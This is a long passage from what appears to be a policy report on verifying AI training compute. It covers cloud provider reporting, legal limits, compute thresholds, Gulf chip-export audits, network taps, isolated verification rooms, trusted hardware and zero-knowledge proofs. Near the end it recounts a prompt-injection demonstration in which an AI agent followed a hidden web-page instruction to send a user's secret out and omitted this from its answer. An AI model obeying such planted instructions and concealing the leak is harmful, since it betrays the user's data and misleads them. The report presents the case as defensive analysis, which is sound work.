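The American order gave cloud companies a small reporting role. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, proposes a much larger one, in which compute providers would secure the hardware and the models on it, keep records of large customers' compute use, verify what those customers tell the government, and cut off customers who break the rules. The paper treats reporting to the government as a separate step, so a provider could keep records for years and pass them on only when the law requires it.

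Other industries already work this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some, and banks keep records and look for money laundering. Heim and colleagues would limit the duties to customers near the frontier to reduce cost and intrusion. They would also extend the order's identity checks and training reports to cover American customers as well as foreign ones.

Cloud providers could estimate a customer's compute from records they already hold. Without access to the customer's code and data, however, they could not confirm what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A provider could therefore support the chip-hours figure a developer reports under Annex XI, but not the rest of the developer's documentation.

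The scheme is weakest where the developer and the provider are the same company. Heim and colleagues want internal use to count as well, so that a company such as Meta can't avoid the duties by using its own chips. That closes the legal gap, but the company would still be reporting on itself. Customers could also move to countries with looser rules, so Heim and colleagues consider international adoption necessary for the scheme to succeed. They also concede that oversight may make American providers less attractive to foreign governments.

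### Constitutional limits in the United States

Lu examines what the US government could require of cloud companies without violating the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Lu distinguishes objective measurements, such as processing power used or length of training, from demands that a provider judge a customer's model or open its data.

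Lu argues that a routine report of objective measurements is probably lawful. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose much of their constitutional privacy in information they have given to someone else, and a cloud company necessarily knows how many chips a customer rents. Customers have a stronger claim that they expected privacy for their encrypted files if they control the encryption keys or use confidential computing, in which the work takes place in a protected part of the hardware that the provider can't read. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer both.

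A provider could also become the government's agent. Lu argues that a court might treat a provider's monitoring of its customers as a search by the state if the provider has no business reason of its own to do it. Recording chip-hours doesn't raise this problem, because the provider needs them for billing. It would have a weaker justification for running a classifier on every customer's power readings solely to satisfy a regulator.

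Lu argues on First Amendment grounds that the government would be compelling speech if it made providers write tools to decrypt customers' data, because computer code can be a form of expression. This objection applies much less to the compute reports considered here, which need no decryption.

Lu's criticism does apply to Commerce's proposed rule for cloud companies. That rule covered foreign training runs whose models might aid malicious cyber activity, but it didn't specify how a provider would know what a model could do. To find out, the provider might have had to look at the training data or the model itself. The provider would also have reported more ordinary identity details, such as names, addresses, payment sources and IP addresses. A rule based only on chip-hours and customer identity would avoid most of this problem, though it would also cover harmless models of the same size.

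Workload classification falls in between, because the readings are objective but the conclusion that a customer is secretly training a model is an inference, and sometimes a wrong one. A regulator would have a stronger legal position if it asked the provider for raw totals and drew the inference itself. These are predictions about how courts would rule, and a judge could disagree about the privacy of detailed readings.

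### Compute as a proxy for risk

Critics object to the thresholds themselves, because the amount of compute used to train a model doesn't determine how dangerous it is. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made this argument in 2024 when he vetoed a state safety bill that used a compute threshold, warning that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. The Llama example supports part of his point, because a change in training data can raise a small model's test scores without showing up in its utilisation readings.

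Compute thresholds also become less effective as training methods improve. Chaudhry, who supports reporting, notes that models are becoming more capable while needing less computation. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, far below the American threshold and just above the European one. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, and this inference compute doesn't count toward its training total.

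As chips get cheaper, more companies cross a fixed compute threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, reaching the European threshold with H100s already costs only about $14 million. A threshold can therefore become too low to spare small developers while still missing some dangerous models.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute is the only one of these measures a developer knows before training starts. Dangerous abilities can be tested only once a model exists, and by then someone could steal its weights. A threshold also costs little to apply, and *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that it confines the duties to the few developers able to afford that much compute. On this view, regulators use the threshold to choose which developers to question, then use the answers and tests to establish the risk.

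Both sets of rules include ways to adjust or depart from their compute thresholds. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data and let the Commerce Department update the thresholds. The AI Act allows the Commission to change its threshold, to designate a dangerous model below it, and to hear a developer's case that a model above it is harmless. These provisions answer the objection that the law treats high compute use as proof of danger. They are less effective for dangerous models below the threshold, because the developers have no duty to notify the Commission, which must learn about the models some other way.

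The filter also depends on honest totals, and under the present rules the company being regulated does the measuring itself.

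## Reporting and outside auditors at Gulf data centres with American chips

The Gulf has the closest existing practice to outside supervision of a training cluster. The US Commerce Department attaches security and reporting conditions when it allows data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy advanced American chips, and for one of them it has approved an outside security consultant. The conditions are meant to keep the chips and their computing power away from China and other barred users, so the checks focus on where the chips are and who uses them, and much less on how much computation goes into a model.

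### Licences with conditions

On 19 November 2025 Commerce approved the export of up to 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips each to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a Saudi one. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes the department as demanding "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would monitor compliance. Commerce negotiates such conditions separately for each licence, and its announcement did not give the details, so the public can't tell how often G42 or Humain must report, or whether they must report chip-hours.

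Smuggling explains much of the official interest. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper by a consulting firm with a stake in these arrangements, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into mainland China by the end of 2025. Buyers in China can also rent chips abroad. Heim and Egan (2023) argued in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that the United States had no control over how a chip was used after export, whereas a cloud company could see how much each customer used and cut the customer off. Licence conditions can give the United States some of that control over chips that a foreign company owns.

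### The Data Center Validated End User rule

The most detailed public model of such conditions is the Data Center Validated End User rule of October 2024. It lets the Commerce Department approve a data centre in advance, so exporters can ship chips there without applying for a licence each time. Data centres in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, don't qualify. Commerce expected about ten applications.

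The application described in the Federal Register includes a list of the applicant's current and potential customers, its security arrangements, its plan for logging and monitoring, and the amount of compute each use requires. The host country's government must also give assurances. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments review the application, and BIS said it would publish the name and location of each approved data centre.

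An approved data centre then reports to BIS twice a year, by 15 July and 15 January. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* lists four items, which the data centre supplies "as appropriate":

| Item in the report | Use in estimating compute | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Current inventory of the chips received | The number of chips | Which job each chip worked on |
| When the chips arrived and who received them | The longest time each chip could have run | Idle time and breakdowns |
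| A description of how the compute is being used | A rough division between kinds of work | Any required unit, such as chip-hours or FLOP |
| Current customers, with a description of their use | Who could have trained a model | The size of each customer's training runs |

The first two items give a regulator the upper limit N × L × H more reliably than the European documentation, which doesn't require the number of chips. The data centre must also let BIS review its records on site, so officials can compare the inventory with the machines. That brings the chip count closer to an auditor's own measurement than a self-report alone would.

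The other two items are much weaker evidence. Even if a Blackwell chip were only as fast as an H100, which understates its speed considerably, 35,000 of them at 40 percent utilisation would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over eight days. A six-monthly report could therefore cover more than 20 runs of that size under a heading such as "language model development". Heim and Egan proposed that cloud companies tell Commerce every six months how much compute was contracted to each region. They also wanted the companies to report customers who were approaching a compute threshold, in case those customers were splitting a large run among several providers.

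### The rule's present status

The rule is still a useful model, but its legal status is unclear. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule rewrote the programme and created a "national" authorisation, which the bulletin *New BIS License Types C76* describes. Applicants had to explain how they would verify that chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

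In May 2025 BIS announced it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, and said it would publish a regulation to formalise the rescission and issue a replacement later. Commerce sent a replacement to other departments for review in early 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Alvarez & Marsal. BIS's *Information Required in Requests for VEU Authorization* shows that in June 2026 the regulations still contained the programme's January 2025 wording, although the government had said it would not enforce that version. The law firm Pillsbury says this leaves companies to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

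G42 and the Saudi university discussed below received individual licences, so this confusion doesn't release them from the licence conditions. A 2026 legal overview on Mondaq puts the civil penalty for breaking export rules at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value involved, whichever is greater. Criminal cases can bring up to 20 years in prison. A licence holder that wants the next generation of chips has another reason to comply.

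### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42's press release on the November approval said that its system of controls, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the new chips and had approval under Commerce and BIS guidelines. A month earlier, while G42's licences were still pending, Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported a similar description of the controls, saying they were designed to exceed licence conditions. At that point, the US government had approved chips for use in the Emirates only by American companies such as Oracle.

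The approval suggests that officials found the controls acceptable, but most details of how they work are not public. In a paper, Alvarez & Marsal describe G42's approach as built into its computing platform and heavily automated, and say that BIS has referred to it as a model for future licences. That praise deserves less weight because the paper's authors helped design and implement the system while working for another firm. The paper names no outside consultant who now checks the system.

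The paper's evidence of success is also weaker than it looks. The paper cites a highly ranked G42 cluster, but the cluster is in Buffalo, New York, so it doesn't show how G42 controls exported chips in the Emirates. The paper also cites two language models, Med42 and Jais 2. Med42 dates from October 2023, and Jais 2 came out 20 days after the November approval, so neither is much evidence about the chips in that licence. Even a model trained on those chips would show only that G42 could work under the controls.

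G42 is a harder case than a university because it sells computing to others. An approved customer can use rented chips to serve its own customers, which Alvarez & Marsal call "vicarious use" and consider difficult to observe in real time. A customer list would then include the company renting chips from G42 but not the people it trains models for.

### KAUST's Shaheen III

More is publicly known about the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. The GPU partition of its supercomputer, Shaheen III, has 2,800 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each combining an H100 GPU with a CPU. TechAfrica News (2025) and Zawya both report that KAUST took ownership of the chips from the manufacturer, HPE, in October 2025 in compliance with BIS licence conditions. Their wording is so similar that they are probably repeating one announcement.

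KAUST's user guide, *Shaheen III GPU*, describes some of the controls. Users must log in through a virtual desktop with a password and a second proof of identity, and may not use the GPUs while travelling in countries under an American arms embargo. KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026) adds that the working storage is encrypted. Each user is limited to 64 GPUs unless they justify needing more.

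That last limit probably exists to share the machine fairly, but it also restricts training. At 40 percent utilisation, 64 of these GPUs would need more than 12 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, while the whole partition could do it in about three and a half months. A user who wanted to train a model with that much compute would have to ask for far more GPUs, and the request would leave a record.

KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) requires staff to check users and outside organisations against the US government's screening list, and bans military, intelligence and weapons work. On Shaheen III's CPU partition, project leaders submit a detailed proposal and report on their activities at least every three months. These terms don't cover the GPU partition, whose licence may be stricter.

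University staff do much of the daily checking. The duties of an export compliance manager at KAUST include screening Shaheen III users, reviewing research proposals, collecting evidence that the university meets its licence conditions, and supporting audits, according to a job advertisement. The post is in the university's legal office, so the person who collects this evidence works for the licence holder.

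### The approved consultant

The outside party is Alvarez & Marsal's national security and trade practice. The firm discloses in a footnote to the white paper that it serves as the Commerce-approved "Third-Party Security Consultant" for the GPU partition. The paper also recommends making this kind of role permanent in American export policy, which would create more work for such firms. It acknowledges this interest and asks readers to take it into account. KAUST's documents and the news reports support the paper's account of the licence and the access controls, but the claim that Commerce approved the consultant rests on the firm's own statement.

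The paper describes what an outside verifier should do in general, without listing the consultant's duties at KAUST. The verifier would be involved from the design of the data centre through its daily operation. Its work would cover six areas:

- the security of the building and network
- users' identities and the approval of their projects
- the vetting of staff
- the data centre's ownership and foreign investors
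- the hardware inventory, by serial number, and the handling of trained weights
- monitoring and reports to the government

Commerce approves the consultant, but the paper does not explain who selects or pays it. The paper lists hiring an outside party among an operator's largest compliance costs, which suggests that the operator pays. This wouldn't disqualify the consultant, since auditors in other industries also take fees from the companies they examine, but it does give the consultant a reason to keep the operator happy.

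The reporting line matters for the same reason. Alvarez & Marsal want compliance to be transparent to the licensing authority, BIS, but their paper doesn't establish whether the consultant at KAUST reports to BIS directly or through the university. If the university sees a draft first, it could press for changes. A consultant that helped design the controls would also be partly checking its own work. Alvarez & Marsal leave conflict-of-interest rules for others to settle, which is reasonable given their position, but the paper therefore can't show how independent the present arrangement is.

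For some chip exports to China, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also calls for an independent third party, but its job is to test the chips. A laboratory can do that once, before shipment, whereas a consultant at a working data centre has to keep track of changing users and projects.

### Access to customers' work

It isn't publicly known whether the consultant sees what KAUST's researchers run. Without looking at their code or data, a consultant could still check that each job belonged to an approved user and project, because the university already has approved projects, user accounts and records from Slurm, its scheduler. This check would catch an unapproved user but could miss an approved researcher whose work differed from the proposal.

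Alvarez & Marsal concede that checking what customers actually do is "only partially solved". One way is to inspect the inputs and outputs of their work, but this conflicts with customer confidentiality and with European and Gulf data laws. The other is telemetry that shows the kind of work without its content. The workload classifiers described earlier attempt this, but so far only in small experiments. Alvarez & Marsal also say that some operators are developing AI tools to review use and outputs, at varying stages of maturity, but give no results for them.

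### From chip control to training compute

The Gulf arrangements show that Commerce can keep imposing obligations on a data centre after the chips have left the United States, and that at least one operator will accept an outside consultant as part of the deal. KAUST's machine also stayed useful under these controls, ranking 22nd in the world for speed in June 2026. That ranking doesn't show whether the controls would detect cheating, which would take published audit findings or a test in which someone tried to break the rules. Alvarez & Marsal say that the approach is "already working" but offer neither.

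Verifying training compute would require a further step, but a fairly easy one for KAUST. Its scheduler assigns whole four-GPU machines to one job at a time, so each project's chip-hours are simple to add up. The partition can supply about 12.3 million chip-hours in six months, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 7 million of them. An auditor with complete scheduler logs would be very unlikely to miss a run that large, but would still need utilisation records and the researchers' declarations of what each job was for. There is no public record of the consultant making this calculation.

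Auditing would be much harder at G42, because the company has more chips and its customers expect privacy. A customer could also split a training run between G42 and another provider, in which case an auditor at G42 would see only part of it.

Alvarez & Marsal estimate that copying the KAUST arrangement elsewhere would take 12 to 36 months for a large programme starting from nothing, and cost less than a tenth of the programme's total spending. They expect the main constraint to be a shortage of people who understand export law, cloud systems and AI security. They acknowledge that KAUST and G42 had unusual advantages, including support from heads of state and conditions negotiated for each project.

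A government that wanted to supervise its own developers this way would also need a different source of authority. The Commerce Department can set terms in the Gulf because buyers there need its permission to get the chips. A company training a model in Texas needs no export licence, so the department can't use one to make it accept an auditor.

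## Sealed records that are checked without being handed over

An auditor with legal access to a cluster must still check its records without taking the company's secrets off site. The penalties described earlier apply only after an official has leaked a secret. Engineers have therefore proposed that the company keep its records and give the regulator only a short fingerprint of each. The company would later open a few randomly chosen records in a guarded room on its own site. Nobody has built the whole system, but some of its parts already work.

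### Leaks from readings without content

Even monthly totals, which contain no weights, code or training data, can reveal a company's schedule. A cluster of 16,384 chips can supply about 11.8 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the company reported 11 million for three months and then 6 million, a rival could guess that the main training run had ended halfway through the fourth month and that a new model might follow soon.

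In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the national-security magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) warns that even a series of totals may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Outage records may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine this data with satellite images, hiring information and publications, or store it and analyse it again years later with better software.

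Physical readings can also expose the design of a model. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) describes how to infer the design from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. A classifier first estimates the number and types of layers, and further models then estimate each layer's settings. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes a similar attack on a commercial accelerator, in which each type of layer left its own pattern in the power and electromagnetic signals. Counting the layers was harder on hardware that does many things in parallel. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that recovering the weights from power readings is harder than people think.

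Auditors face a trade-off, because the evidence that is hardest to fake can also reveal the most. A chip counter read once a second averages over many layers, so it should leak much less than Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe, but it is also easier to fake.

### Coarser and later reports

A regulator can reduce the leak by asking for less, but each reduction rules out a check it could otherwise have made:

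| Change to the report | What it hides from a rival | What the regulator loses |
|---|---|---|
| A quarterly total instead of an hourly log | When a run stopped and how fast engineers repaired it | Comparing the total with stops, restarts and checkpoints |
| One total for all of a company's sites | The size of any one cluster | Comparing a site's total with its chip list or electricity meter |
| The full log, six months late | The company's present schedule | Questioning a run before it ends |
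| A total rounded to the nearest million chip-hours | Small changes in efficiency | Noticing up to half a million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP on H100s at 40 percent utilisation |

Delay is the most serious of these problems if the purpose is to get a warning. The Llama 3.1 run would have taken 78 days on its full set of chips, so a similar run that began in early January would be over before the first quarterly report. Daley points out that a system provides information but no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

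A regulator enforcing a compute threshold needs only an accurate total of the compute used. But checking that total requires the detailed records that the regulator has agreed not to collect.

### Fingerprints instead of records

A cryptographic commitment resolves part of this conflict, because it ties a company to a record that the regulator hasn't read. The company runs the record through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of, say, 32 bytes. If anyone changes one character of the file, the fingerprint changes. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from its fingerprint, or to make a second file with the same fingerprint. By the estimate in the first section, 16,000 chips produce up to 200 gigabytes of logs a day, but the regulator would receive only the 32-byte fingerprint.

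A short record can be guessed from its fingerprint. If a record contained only the number of chips in use, anyone with the fingerprint could compute the fingerprint of every number up to 100,000 and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before computing the fingerprint.

A commitment shows that nobody has changed a record since the operator sealed it, but the record may have been false when it was sealed. An operator could seal its scheduler and interruption logs today with ordinary software, though they would still be self-reports. Sealing them every hour would make the operator settle on its account of each hour before it knew which hours the regulator would ask about. Stronger evidence requires something outside the operator's control to observe the work.

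### Network taps

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes doing this with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. The paper is an open draft that invites corrections, and it is written for a treaty between rival states that suspect each other of cheating and spying. Cankaya wants equipment that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 percent.

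Recording works as follows:

1. A tap on each link between a group of AI servers and the outside copies everything that passes, including users' requests and the model's answers.
2. The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets without interpreting the contents, and signs it.
3. The hashes leave over an optical fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, sends the same light to the operator and to the verifier (the party doing the checking).
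4. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
5. The operator keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and writes a list of what each series of hashes represents.

The operator also passes the outgoing signal through its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light. The verifier then checks that the hashes came through unchanged. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because each can observe what those chips send. Both sides must still inspect the splitters and cabling, which contain no software.

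Taps of this general kind are already in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Oxford and elsewhere, has already proposed sealing a cluster's traffic, using "digital perimeters" that commit to all of it.

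A less intrusive method is to limit how much data the machines can exchange. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that such limits require measuring only the amount and rate of traffic, whereas taps usually record its content. But a verifier with only these measurements has nothing to rerun and so can't confirm what a particular job was.

Taps suit inference better than training. A group of a few hundred accelerators can serve a model by itself, so a tap at the group's edge can capture requests and answers without touching the much faster links inside. Training uses those fast links at every step, so Cankaya's design would need either one perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps on the internal links, which would probably have to record random samples. The design is therefore better suited to checking a claim that a cluster only serves customers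 than to measuring a training run.

### Inside the isolated room

The verifier can challenge any of the sealed records later, even years later if the operator still has them. The operator doesn't send them out of the building, even in encrypted form. They go into an isolated area of the data centre that contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The check then runs in seven steps:

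1. The verifier sends in the hashes it has chosen at random, over a link that carries data in one direction only.
2. The operator supplies the matching traffic and whatever is needed to repeat the work, including the weights, the software versions and the type of chip.
3. Each cluster recomputes the hashes to confirm that these are the records the operator sealed.
4. Each cluster reruns the work and compares the result with the record.
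5. Software tests the work against the agreed rules, such as whether it was training or whether the model was on an approved list.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree.
7. Both sides receive the same answer, in a form they agreed beforehand. If there is no problem, it may consist only of the hashes that the clusters checked.

The weights do enter this room, because nobody can repeat a model's calculations without them. A machine supplied by the verifier works on them directly, but no auditor sees them. The machine has no way to send the weights out, which protects the operator. Cankaya acknowledges that a leak of even a few bits could matter here, and sets stricter limits for this room than for the rest of the data centre. The room could be as small as three server racks, so guards could watch it much more closely than a whole building.

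Arms-control researchers have built a similar system for nuclear warheads, called CIVET. It analysed radiation readings from a warhead and gave inspectors only a yes-or-no result, because the readings would have revealed the design. Rerunning an AI model takes far more complicated equipment. Cankaya proposes letting a commercial accelerator do the heavy arithmetic under the control of a very simple computer. The simple computer gives the accelerator the inputs but not the answer the operator claimed, so a compromised accelerator can't just return that answer.

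Rerunning the work also has to give exactly the same numbers, which is difficult because chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya argues that an operator can make its work repeatable by recording a few details, and that only one of them, the number of requests processed together, changes during inference.

### The chance of catching a false record

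Random checks are effective because the verifier needs to find only one false record. Suppose that a fraction f of the records is false. A record drawn at random is then sound with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws are all sound with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The earlier example of inspecting 300 boards used the same formula. If 1 percent of the records are false, an auditor who checks 300 of them will find at least one false record about 95 percent of the time.

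| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so limiting false records to a given share takes no more checks on a bigger cluster. Suppose the 16,384 chips of the Llama 3.1 run, in servers of eight, produced one record per server per hour, or about 4.4 million records in 90 days. Falsifying 1 percent of them could hide about 350,000 chip-hours, or 5 × 10²³ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, which is a twentieth of the European threshold. To hide a whole run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the operator would have to falsify about a fifth of the records, and 14 checks would be enough for a 95 percent chance of finding a false one.

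These odds depend above all on every workload having left a record. If the operator runs a job in an undeclared building, or on servers whose cable has no tap, all 300 checks could still pass. Cankaya relies on guards, inspections and sensors to keep traffic from bypassing the taps, and treats undeclared data centres as a separate problem. Within a known cluster, compute accounting, which the next section covers, can show whether the records account for all the available chip-hours.

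The operator must also seal the records before it can know which ones the verifier will choose. Otherwise it could falsify only the records it expected to remain closed.

A third assumption is that the checks detect every false record they open. If 1 percent of the records were false and the checks detected only half of the false ones they opened, 300 checks would have a 78 percent chance of catching at least one. The earlier experiments with disguised training suggest that missed detections matter, at least where the check relies on a classifier instead of rerunning the work.

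An operator could put all its hidden work into one enormous record among 10,000. If the verifier checked 300 records, each equally likely to be drawn, there would be only a 3 percent chance that the enormous one was among them. The verifier can raise that chance by drawing records in proportion to the chip-hours they cover.

Large records also take a lot of computing to rerun. In Meta's test on 98,000 H100s, one training step took about 20 seconds, or roughly 550 chip-hours. A room with 64 of these chips would need more than eight hours to repeat one step, even if the model fitted in their memory, and about 107 days to repeat 300. A verifier of training would therefore have to seal and check small pieces of a step.

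Cankaya accepts uncertain detection because an operator that wants to keep its cheating secret has to escape every check. On this view, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. With a 26 percent chance of detection, that loss would have to be about four times the gain.

### Faults and fraud

A failed check doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Cankaya distinguishes three results:

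| Result in the isolated room | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| The record is missing or doesn't match its hash | The operator has failed the challenge |
| Rerunning the work gives a different result | A false description of the work, a technical fault, or different work from what the operator claimed |
| The clusters disagree with one another | A fault or tampering in the room; no answer leaves until someone investigates |

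The rule on missing records is strict, since disks do fail, but an operator can protect itself by keeping a second copy. The second result is harder to deal with because chips sometimes return wrong answers without reporting an error, as Meta's engineers found on seven machines, and the software that reruns the work can have faults too. Even if only one in 1,000 checks of honest work failed for these reasons, 300 checks would have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm, and four rounds of 300 checks would have a 70 percent chance.

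If the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, the system would soon become unworkable, but it would deter nobody if it accepted every technical excuse. Cankaya wants a test period to find the usual sources of error, followed by an agreed procedure in which each unexplained failure leads to more disclosure. The number of failures would help the verifier distinguish honest errors from false records. If honest errors caused one check in 1,000 to fail, the verifier should expect 0.3 failures in 300 checks. If another 1 percent of the records were false, it should expect about three more.

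The verifier could also use disagreement among the clusters to spy. Its machine could give a wrong verdict on purpose, and the verifier would learn one bit of information from the missing answer. Cankaya would therefore limit the number of such failures and investigate if there were more. How to decide who was at fault remains open, and the paper treats it as partly a political question.

### Trusted execution environments

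An operator could avoid much of this equipment by running the check on its own chips, inside a trusted execution environment. This protected hardware, used for confidential computing, keeps the machine's owner from reading the data inside it. The regulator could approve a program that reads the full logs and outputs only the total compute, and attestation would show that the operator was running that program.

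This is the most mature of the alternatives. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says it is possible today on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, at a limited scale and for computations of low sensitivity. It expects that data centres would need serious investment in security before the approach could be used for extremely sensitive work. Harack and colleagues set out two approaches to confidential computing that outsiders could verify.

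The weakness is that everyone has to trust the chip's maker. A regulator may accept that for a company's annual report, but Cankaya doubts that a government would rely on commercial hardware from a rival country. Cankaya also notes that there is no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. The isolated room therefore uses several machines from different suppliers.

Protecting a program from the machine's owner also doesn't stop the program from leaking data. In a demonstration in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a user gave a made-up secret to an AI agent running in a protected virtual machine. The agent then read a web page containing a hidden instruction to send the secret to an outside address. It sent the secret and didn't mention this in its answer. The paper's prototype, CORDE, declares each outgoing request before it leaves,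 so the user can find the leak afterwards. An AI system that inspected an operator's records would face the same danger, because the operator could hide instructions in them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With zero-knowledge proofs, a verifier's machine would not need to handle the secrets. A company can prove that a calculation it has committed to gave a certain result, without revealing its private inputs. For example, it could prove that a sealed set of weights produced a particular answer, and the verifier would learn nothing else about the weights.

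The difficulty is that the proofs take so much computation to produce. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At half its peak speed, the same chip could run the forward pass itself in about a third of a second, so the proof took more than 2,000 times as long. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), quote an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000, which would bring a $100 million run to $50 trillion.

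Random sampling reduces this work, because the company has to prove only the records that the verifier selects. For a fleet of 200,000 GPUs serving a 13-billion-parameter model, Cankaya calculates that 10 GPUs could produce about 1,100 proofs a day with zkLLM. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.28 percent of requests were false. A model 100 times larger would take about 100 GPUs for the same assurance, or only 0.05 percent of the fleet. The estimate for the larger model assumes that the computation needed for proofs keeps growing as slowly as it did with much smaller models. The calculation also assumes requests of about 2,000 tokens, and longer ones would take more computation.

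Existing proof systems also prove only a close approximation of the original calculation, because they work with whole numbers while accelerators use rounded decimals. The approximation matters little for many uses of inference, but training repeats the calculation so often that small errors add up. Most of these systems also require the company to publish the model's architecture, which it may want to keep secret.

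Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would prove what arithmetic the chips performed while keeping the model's architecture private. The company would seal the architecture, data and starting weights before training, and the intermediate results at every step. When the verifier chose a step, the company would rerun it on its own chips and prove that the results matched the sealed ones. It could use the same method to prove that a run stayed below a compute threshold. The design still needs network taps, because a company could otherwise seal consistent records of a calculation that never took place.

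They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves. Most of the increase comes from making the chips repeat their results exactly, which they measured on eight H100s. A common way of splitting a model among the chips in one machine would add more, because exact repetition there currently cuts communication speed by 64 to 89 percent. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, around the middle of 2029, and list 13 problems to solve first. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that send each token through only part of the network.

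*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers how to check an AI system's conclusions while keeping the underlying data private, such as checking an assessment of whether an employee is fit for work without revealing the medical records. Ideally the check would be both short and zero-knowledge, but earlier theoretical results limit how short it can be when the computation relies on an outside source of answers, even if nothing has to stay secret. Counting the operations in a training run is a much better-defined task than judging such a conclusion.

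| Method | What it relies on | Cost so far | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated room | Guards, inspected cabling, and machines from several suppliers | Not measured; the aim is below 10% of the hardware's cost | Separate parts tested |
| Trusted execution environment | The chipmaker and its keys | Comes with recent chips | In limited use for less sensitive work |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Mathematics, and independent evidence of what ran | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model | Working research systems |
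| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Mathematics, network taps, and exact repetition | Estimated at 2–10% of training, plus the proofs | A design for large-scale pre-training |

### Prototypes by December 2026

The tap is the part that most needs a hardware test. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a version for data centres with more than 100,000 accelerators and simulated it in software. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as many. Hardware should close much of that gap, since other researchers have already built a device that removes hidden signals from traffic at the full speed of such a link. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to produce a demonstration.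 In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya also calls for tests of whether factories could make enough taps in time, and suggests starting with inference only.

Work on the isolated room has gone a little further. Cankaya wrote software that exactly reproduces the arithmetic of Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but it isn't yet efficient. TrustGuard is the closest example of a way to control what leaves the room. It is a small device that checks an untrusted processor's work before letting its output through. Its prototype has only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough to make a mathematical proof of its correctness feasible.

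Hausenloy and Li tested the AI model Claude as an automated inspector. They gave it readings of power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature. It judged whether the work was training or inference and how large the model being run was, and gave its confidence and reasons. Another system, *Agentic Witnessing*, lets an AI auditor read private files but answer only true, false, unsure or error. This limits what each answer can reveal, though a verifier that asks enough questions can still learn a lot.

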